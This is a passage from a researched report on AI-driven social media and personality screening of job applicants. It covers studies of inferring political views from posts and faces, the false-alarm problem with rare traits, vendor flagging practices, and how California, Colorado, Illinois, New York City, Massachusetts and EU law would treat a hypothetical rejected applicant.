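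The researchers set aside the comments from those two forums and gave GPT-4o the rest, one forum at a time. The model guessed each user's party and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. When the researchers kept only its most confident guesses about each user, its F1 score on non-political forums was 0.80. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. Here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) On a debating site where 3,511 users had stated their party, the score for non-political debates was 0.69. Party was easier to guess from posts about religion than from posts about sports or fashion, and the model was more confident when a text mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift.

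These users were easier to classify than most applicants would be. All of them had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and the sample had no independents. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to what a recruiter might do. They gave two models the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants and asked whether each person was liberal, moderate or conservative. Of the four traits tested, the models were least accurate on politics, and one model was right less than half the time. In a separate test with invented accounts, models guessed even when X had suspended the account and only a name and picture were visible.

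Other kinds of data have given modest results. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) inferred Australians' preferred party from the ads they had seen and was right 41.6% of the time. Zaman and Garimella (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026) had a model infer how 212 people in India had voted. It scored 0.52 using their ChatGPT histories and lower using their Google and YouTube records. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then rate the accuracy of what two models had inferred about their politics. The students found GPT 4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Like users' ratings of Crystal's profiles, these ratings may be generous.

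Models identify political views much more accurately when someone states an opinion outright. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a Llama model sorted political statements into left and right with 98% accuracy on one test set and 84.5% on another. Assistants in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could place invented users on a political scale, but only after those users had revealed their views over seven turns. A vendor could truthfully quote figures like these while selling guesses about people who have said nothing political.

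### Faces

The most disputed claim is that a photograph is enough to predict a person's political orientation. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, ran an open-source facial recognition program on profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site. The program turned each face into a list of numbers, and a regression model learned to predict political orientation from them. The model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for humans. Its accuracy was 69% when it compared people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

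The 72% figure is how often the model could tell which was which when given one liberal and one conservative. But a recruiter looks at one applicant at a time, so the more relevant figure is how many individuals the model would classify correctly. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would get only about 66% right. Kosinski also left out roughly half of the dating site's users, including centrists and people who didn't know their own politics.

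It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the face itself. Kosinski found that head angle alone gave 58% accuracy. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) discovered that their model was using men's shirt collars to classify Danish election candidates. After they cropped the collars out, the model reached 61% accuracy.

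Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tried to remove such clues. They photographed 591 people in black T-shirts, without makeup, jewelry or facial hair, facing the camera with neutral expressions. The correlation with political orientation fell to 0.22 once they controlled for age, gender and ethnicity. By the formula used earlier for personality scores, that puts about 57% of people on the correct side of the median. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* calls this accuracy weak and argues that even this result may reflect posture, since the parts of the face that mattered most are those whose proportions change most when someone tilts their head.

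The European Union bans most software that infers political opinions from faces. None of the screening companies discussed here advertises it.

### Rare views and false alarms

Most of these tests had similar numbers of people on each side. An employer is more likely to worry about an uncommon view, and when few people hold a view, a much larger share of those flagged for it are flagged wrongly.

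Suppose that 5% of applicants hold some extreme view. A tool detects 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of everyone else (its specificity). The chance that a flagged applicant holds the view is:

$$P(\text{view} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%$$

Out of 1,000 applicants, the tool flags 40 of the 50 who hold the view and 190 who don't. An employer that rejects everyone flagged will turn away those 190 people and still miss ten who hold the view.

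| Share of applicants who hold the view | Share of flagged applicants who hold it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

If 5% of applicants have the trait the tool looks for, it would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of the other applicants, instead of 20%, for even half its flags to be correct. A recruiter can catch some of the mistakes by reading the posts behind a flag, but not if the tool provides only a score.

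### What vendors mean by fit

Conformity has no agreed measure. Products that come close to measuring it may rate how well someone suits a company, how much they tend to follow rules and get along with others, or whether they post about contentious subjects. These ratings can disagree, since someone might follow every rule at work and still support strikes.

Culture fit is the vaguest of these ideas. Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Background Screening* lists "cultural misalignment" as a workplace risk alongside violence and harassment, without defining it. Fama has a "Community" category for volunteering and donations, which it says can show the causes a candidate is passionate about. The category is meant to help candidates, but a person's causes often reveal their political views.

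Agreeableness and conscientiousness scores are closer to measures of obedience than of political views, but personality and politics overlap. In Kosinski's Facebook sample, liberals were more open to experience and slightly less conscientious than conservatives. Openness scores alone identified the liberal in 65% of liberal-conservative pairs, and conscientiousness scores alone did so in 54%. An employer that preferred applicants with low openness scores would therefore tend to hire more conservatives, perhaps without intending to.

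Ferretly restricts its Big Five scores to uses the FCRA doesn't cover, partly because it is hard to disclose a full report when the software's inputs are a "black box". But according to Ferretly's *FCRA Settings*, the customer turns the FCRA restrictions on or off with a checkbox, so the safeguard depends on a recruiter choosing the right setting.

Vendors are least consistent about political speech. Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes* describes a "Politics/Government" flag for posts on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the environment. In *Surfacing Political Speech with Social Media Screening*, Ferretly vice president Jaime Frankos tells companies they need to understand applicants' "visible stance" on elections and the Israel-Hamas war. Yet Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening Software* says reports exclude political affiliation. Ferretly may mean only that it omits party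 labels, but a post about abortion often lets an employer infer the party. Another vendor, CNet Technologies, lists "Politics/government risks" among its flags in SHRM's *Social Media Screening* directory entry.

Fama is more restrained and generally doesn't flag "mainstream political beliefs", according to its list of flags. It treats a post advocating gun control as acceptable. Rogers writes in *Social Media Screening* that Social Intelligence, which Fama has since bought, similarly counts a political post only if it is also racist, violent, sexually explicit or evidence of a crime. But customers can add their own search terms. Ferretly allows up to 500, and Fama's *Keyword Groups* explains how to search for every word that shares a root. A customer who entered "union" or "strike" could find Dana's reposts without using any political flag.

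These documents show what employers can buy, but there seem to be no public data on how many employers turn on a politics flag, which keywords they enter or how many applicants they reject as a result. The nearest evidence is indirect. Rasmussen and colleagues cite research in which people involved in hiring said they were willing to discriminate by ideology.

### What private employers may do

The FCRA doesn't forbid political content in covered reports. If a report accurately says that Dana supports strikes, the Act lets the freight company reject her for it, as long as the company follows the required procedures.

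Federal discrimination law doesn't list politics as a protected trait. According to a 2008 New York Law Journal article, federal law generally allows political discrimination in private workplaces, though people often assume it is illegal. An applicant may still have a claim if the political view is also a religious belief, or if a political filter excludes more people of one race.

State laws fill part of the gap. The National Law Review lists at least 19 jurisdictions that give private employees some protection for political affiliation or activity. Colorado and North Dakota generally protect any lawful activity outside work, according to *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Some other jurisdictions protect little more than campaigning. The table compares three of the laws.

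| | What it protects | A view that software guessed | Dana's strike posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Political activity and affiliation, against employers' policies and threats | Unclear if the person has done nothing political | Possibly, as support for a cause |
| New York | Running for office, campaigning for a candidate or political fundraising, outside work | Probably not | Not as political activity |
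| District of Columbia | Political affiliation, meaning belonging to or endorsing a party | Yes, if the guess is about a party | Not by themselves |

Lawyers disagree about California's law. Littler describes sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code as prohibiting discrimination for political purposes. SHRM points out that neither section directly mentions discrimination over expressed views. Section 1101 concerns an employer's rules and policies, so a manager who rejects one applicant on a whim may not violate it. Screening software could make a policy easier to prove. If an employer sets the software to flag political posts and routinely rejects the people flagged, the settings are a written record of the practice. California's supreme court applied these sections to job applicants in 1979, in a case about a telephone company that refused to hire gay people.

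New York's law expressly covers refusals to hire, but *Maintaining Civility Post Election*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that few activities count as political. The law protects knocking on doors for a candidate, but not a taste in music that leads a model to label someone a Democrat. The District's law covers inferred views best because it prohibits discrimination based on "actual or perceived" affiliation, so an applicant wrongly labeled a Republican could sue.

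### Public employers and unions

The First Amendment binds government employers. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that they generally cannot make party loyalty a condition of hiring, except in jobs where it is a legitimate requirement. Government employers have more freedom to act against speech that would disrupt their work. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the city demoted a police detective after colleagues saw him holding a mayoral candidate's yard sign, which he was collecting for his mother. The Court let him sue because the city had acted on the belief that he supported the candidate, even though he didn't. The same reasoning should help an applicant whom a public agency rejects because of a wrong prediction about their politics.

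Ferretly's *Freedom of Speech and Social Media Checks* states that "public organizations are not bound by the constitutional right to free speech". This is wrong if "public organizations" includes government bodies. Ferretly sells to government bodies, and its *Government Agencies* (2025) offers reports on behavior that "signals bias, extremism, or poor judgment".

Dana's best protection may come from labor law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars most private employers from refusing to hire people because they support a union, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1941 that the Act covers applicants. If the freight company rejected her over the strike posts, she could complain to the National Labor Relations Board, normally within six months. The Act protects her support for fellow workers but not her opinions on immigration or abortion.

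### Finding out

All these rights depend on knowing the reason for the rejection. If a covered agency supplied the report, Dana would see any flagged post in the copy she gets before the rejection. She can also ask for her file. The CFPB says Ferretly accepts requests by email, although the company has no file on anyone until a customer orders one.

A job applicant would learn little from a low score for "alignment", which could reflect her politics, her job history or both. If a recruiter had instead asked a chatbot whether she seemed likely to cause trouble, she would probably get no report. Her lawyers could demand the recruiter's prompts in a lawsuit, but she would first need a reason to suspect that politics was involved.

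### Safety, reputation and silence

Employers have good reasons to look at some speech. An applicant who has threatened a former coworker may threaten a new one, and a company that knew about the earlier threat could be sued. Fama's *Social Media Screening for Employment Because Behavior Matters* warns of immediate consequences when employees celebrate violence online. Frankos cites the boycott threats against Starbucks after members of its union made statements about the Israel-Hamas war.

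Safety is a reason to search for threats and harassment, but a vendor can do that without flagging political posts in general. Protecting a company's reputation is a broader and weaker reason. It makes sense for a spokesperson, but hardly anyone will boycott a freight company over a delivery coordinator's reposts. The line between bigotry and politics is also hard to draw. *Let's talk politics* (Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks, 2024) describes employers searching personal accounts for signs of religious or racial bias after the Hamas attack on Israel, and people losing jobs and job offers over what they had said about the war. Fisher Phillips warns that current screening software can misread sarcasm, humor and quotations.

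The main objection to political screening is that people will censor themselves. There is little evidence that hiring software causes this. In a 2020 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 32% of employed Americans worried that their political opinions could cost them their job or career opportunities. This shows that the fear exists, but not that screening caused it or that people posted less. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, so people seem to change their behavior when they think someone is watching. But they may fear an employer less than an intelligence agency, although people who need a job may fear an employer more.

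Inference also makes self-censorship less effective. Someone who knows that recruiters search for political posts can delete her own. But if a model can guess her party from what she writes about religion, cars or pop music, she would have to stop posting about those too, and a model might still guess from her name and photograph.

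## State and European rules on automated profiling

If the freight company builds its own model and rates Dana in-house, the FCRA doesn't apply to those scores. Newer rules in several states and the European Union can apply, because they regulate automated decisions about people whether or not anyone bought a consumer report. Most of these rules depend on how much the software influenced the decision. Few require evidence that a score predicts job performance.

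### California

California's civil-rights rules on automated hiring took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing law against job discrimination to software that makes a decision about an applicant or helps a person make one, so they still cover Dana's profile when a recruiter is involved. Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* includes analyzing applicant data from third parties among the rules' examples of covered tasks. The freight company does this when it uses a purchased profile.

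These rules don't entitle Dana to a notice or an explanation. Employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Those records would help an applicant who sues and needs to know how everyone else scored. A test or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry.

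An employer has to justify a score as job-related only if it disadvantages a protected group, so a useless score that treats all groups alike is lawful. Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes a passage that makes an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence. Dana could complain to California's Civil Rights Department and then sue.

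The state's privacy agency has separate rules for software that makes hiring decisions without human involvement. These rules give applicants more information but apply less often. They took effect in January 2026, and employers already using such software have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A recruiter counts as involved only if they understand the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules probably don't apply if the recruiter reads Dana's application as well as her profile. But if the recruiter sorts 400 applicants by score and opens only the top 50 applications, the rules probably apply to the other 350 applicants.

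Employers must notify applicants covered by these rules beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how the software worked and how the result was used. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person. It can also refuse if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This second exception comes closer to requiring validity than any other American hiring rule described here. But it matters only to employers that want to refuse opt-outs, and the agency has not said what evidence would be enough. The rules do not cover insurance decisions, and only the agency and the state attorney general can enforce them.

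California's privacy law also exempts reporting agencies, and the employers who use their reports, for activity that the FCRA regulates. A vendor therefore loses this exemption if it persuades a court that its profiles are not consumer reports.

A third California law, SB 947, offers job applicants little because it mostly protects current employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered it too broad, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports. He approved the new version on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from using software to break labor or civil-rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. Its more detailed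 rules cover disciplining and firing employees.

If the freight company hired Dana and later wanted to rely mainly on a score to fire her, it could not use the score unless a person corroborated it with evidence such as her work or her manager's evaluations. This is sensible for an inferred trait because the employer has to find evidence of carelessness, rather than Dana having to disprove it. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

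### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad act on AI that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. (Mills mistakenly attributes this bill to Connecticut.)

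The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, such as whom to hire. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A recruiter who reads Dana's whole application but lets the personality label decide a close call would therefore trigger the act, though not California's privacy rules. The act also covers an employer that uses its own model.

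The freight company must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, but a prominent link on its website is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting Dana, it must describe in plain language what part the software played. She can then ask for the product's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The company can withhold trade secrets if it tells her so.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this system to the FCRA, and the two have a similar weakness. Dana can have factual errors such as the missing job corrected, but her low conscientiousness score can stay because it is a prediction, and the act "does not require correction of opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

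Her right to human review may be more useful. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have access to the principal factors behind the software's output, and not accept that output by default. A reviewer who saw that late-night posts had lowered her score, and that she works nights, could overrule the score without anyone having to prove what her personality is. But the company has to give her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that has rejected hundreds of people may argue that reviewing all of their cases is not commercially reasonable.

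Nobody has to show that the score is valid, although developers must tell employers about known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and the court then divides fault between the employer and the developer. Contracts that shift one company's share of the blame to the other are void. Goodwin expects this to encourage companies to keep testing their software even though the state no longer requires it. That seems plausible for large vendors that discrimination suits could hurt badly.

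The act leaves some gaps. It excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms forbid that use. A recruiter who ignores those terms might argue that the exclusion still applies, but that recruiter plainly intends the chatbot for a hiring decision. Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance law on outside data are treated as complying with the act in their insurance business.

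### Illinois, New York City and Massachusetts

Illinois has a simpler law, HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 1, 2026. It requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Like California's civil-rights rules, it doesn't require a score to predict anything unless someone alleges discrimination. An applicant can file a charge with the state's human rights department and later go to court.

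New York City requires employers to test some hiring software for group differences, but not for validity. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the law applies, the employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a personality score with no validity could pass.

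Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and few say that it does. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because those with no audit may have concluded that it doesn't cover their software. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

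New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its law on automated hiring tools. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City staff had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the right department. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but no fines appear to have been reported so far. That could change under Sam Levine, a former FTC official who now runs the city's enforcement agency. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

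An older Massachusetts law might stop some character testing altogether. It bans employers from using lie detectors on applicants, whether or not the test works. Its definition of a lie detector includes devices and written examinations used to detect deception or to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy company CVS for a supply chain job in about January 2021 and had to take a HireVue video interview. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he alleges that the interview was a lie detector test and that he would have refused it if he had known this. One question was about integrity, according to the New England Biz Law Update (2024). In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss his claim that CVS had failed to give applicants the legally required notice. CVS had argued that applicants could not sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered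 no injury.

The case settled that July, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so no court decided whether his interview was a lie detector test. Lawyers filed more suits because of the money at stake. Applicants can claim at least $500 per violation, triple any lost wages, and attorney's fees, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice*. A federal court has since dismissed a similar case against JPMorgan Chase over AI interviews, but Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* warns employers not to treat the ruling as an all-clear.

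Dana's label would probably fall outside the Massachusetts law because it describes carelessness rather than dishonesty. A vendor that scored "integrity" would face a greater legal risk.

### Federal threats to the state rules

The FCRA prevents states from regulating certain subjects it covers, including the duties of companies that take adverse action because of a consumer report. In October 2025 the CFPB interpreted this preemption broadly, replacing a 2022 interpretation that left states more room to pass their own laws. If the CFPB is right, an employer that bought Dana's profile might argue that Colorado cannot require it to explain her rejection.

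To make this argument, the employer would have to concede that the profile is a consumer report, which would mean that it needed Dana's written permission and should have given her a copy before rejecting her. The argument also doesn't help an employer that uses its own model, because then there is no consumer report. The CFPB's view doesn't bind courts, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston read the same part of the Act more narrowly in a case about Maine's limits on reporting medical debt.

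The other threat is to state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name. The order cannot repeal state laws, but they can be delayed by lawsuits. Elon Musk's company x.AI brought a federal suit over the 2024 act, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could also delay the replacement.

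The new act is probably easier to defend because it mostly requires companies to disclose information and no longer requires them to prevent discriminatory results. The civil-rights rules in California and Illinois are even easier to defend, since they largely apply general discrimination law to new tools.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of profiling. The bans took effect in February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can apply to an American vendor if someone uses its system's output in the EU.

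The ban on social scoring comes closest to Dana's case. It covers software that evaluates people over time based on their social behavior or their known, inferred or predicted personality. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to harm in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to harm that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behavior. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gave the example of a life insurer that sets prices using unrelated information about people's spending.

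The profile used jokes and late-night posts from Dana's private life against her at work, which appears to fit the AI Act's ban on social scoring. But the Act also has detailed rules for software that evaluates job candidates, and it would be strange for lawmakers to regulate a product they had already prohibited. A court could reconcile the two by allowing scores based on résumés and interviews while treating scores based on unrelated personal posts as social scoring. No court seems to have decided this yet.

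Two other bans cover biometric data, such as faces and voices. Employers may not use such data to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission includes job candidates in this protection. No one may use biometric data to infer a particular person's political opinions or trade union membership. Neither ban covers text, so under the AI Act, software may still guess Dana's politics from her posts. Software that scores conscientiousness from a video could also fall outside the emotion ban, because conscientiousness is not an emotion.

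The EU AI Act classifies most hiring software that it doesn't ban as "high-risk", along with software that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance. Car insurance software is not on the high-risk list. The Act exempts some minor tools, but never those that profile people. Vendors of high-risk software must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, allow for human oversight, and state how accurate the product is. Employers must tell candidates that they are using it. A rejected candidate can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the software's role in the decision.

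These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. They come closer to a validity requirement than anything in the American hiring laws, because a product's accuracy must be appropriate to its intended purpose. If a vendor sells a score for choosing good coordinators, showing that the score agrees with a questionnaire should not be enough. But vendors of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, so a weak test could go unnoticed until a regulator asked to see it. Candidates can complain to a regulator but cannot claim damages under the AI Act itself.

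### Two judgments on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives Dana stronger rights. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result.

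Vendors could once argue that the EU's rule on automated decisions didn't apply to them because their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain how the score was calculated, because the agency could say that it had not made the decision and the lender would not know.

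This reasoning fits personality vendors well. If the freight company relied heavily on the label, the vendor could not avoid the GDPR's restriction by arguing that a recruiter clicked "reject". The restriction would not apply if the recruiter gave the label little weight. The court left national judges to decide how strong the influence was in each case.

A second judgment, in February 2025, involved an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her own data had produced the result. Giving her only a formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to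 a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

Such an explanation would help Dana more than anything the FCRA offers. In the invented model, posting at ordinary hours would have raised her score from 3.2 to 3.4, or about the 25th percentile, which is outside the bottom fifth that the vendor labels "low".

The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions and trade union membership. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this includes information that can be deduced from other data. Software that inferred an illness from Dana's nine-month gap would therefore be processing health data, which generally requires her explicit consent or another specific exception. The exception for information that a person has clearly made public might apply to her strike posts, but she never announced that she had been ill.

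People can sue under the GDPR for financial losses and distress. The law requires personal data to be accurate, but it doesn't clearly require an inference to be a good predictor. These rights may weaken because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier to justify when they relate to a contract.

### Dana's profile in three places

The table assumes that the recruiter relied mainly on the label and only skimmed Dana's application.

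| | California | Colorado, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | Civil-rights rules: yes. Privacy rules: perhaps, if skimming is not real human review and the FCRA exemption doesn't apply | Yes, because the label affected the outcome | GDPR: yes. AI Act's high-risk rules: from December 2027 |
| What does Dana receive? | Nothing automatic under the civil-rights rules. Under the privacy rules, a notice, access to an explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | A notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of facts, and human review if commercially reasonable | An explanation of how her data produced the label, and usually human review and a chance to contest the decision |
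| Must anyone show that the score is valid? | Only if it disadvantages a protected group, or if the employer refuses opt-outs because the software works | No | Not clearly under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the vendor must show accuracy suited to the product's purpose |
| Who can sue? | Dana, for discrimination. Only the state, over privacy | Only the attorney general, though Dana can sue under existing discrimination law | Dana, under the GDPR. Regulators enforce the AI Act |
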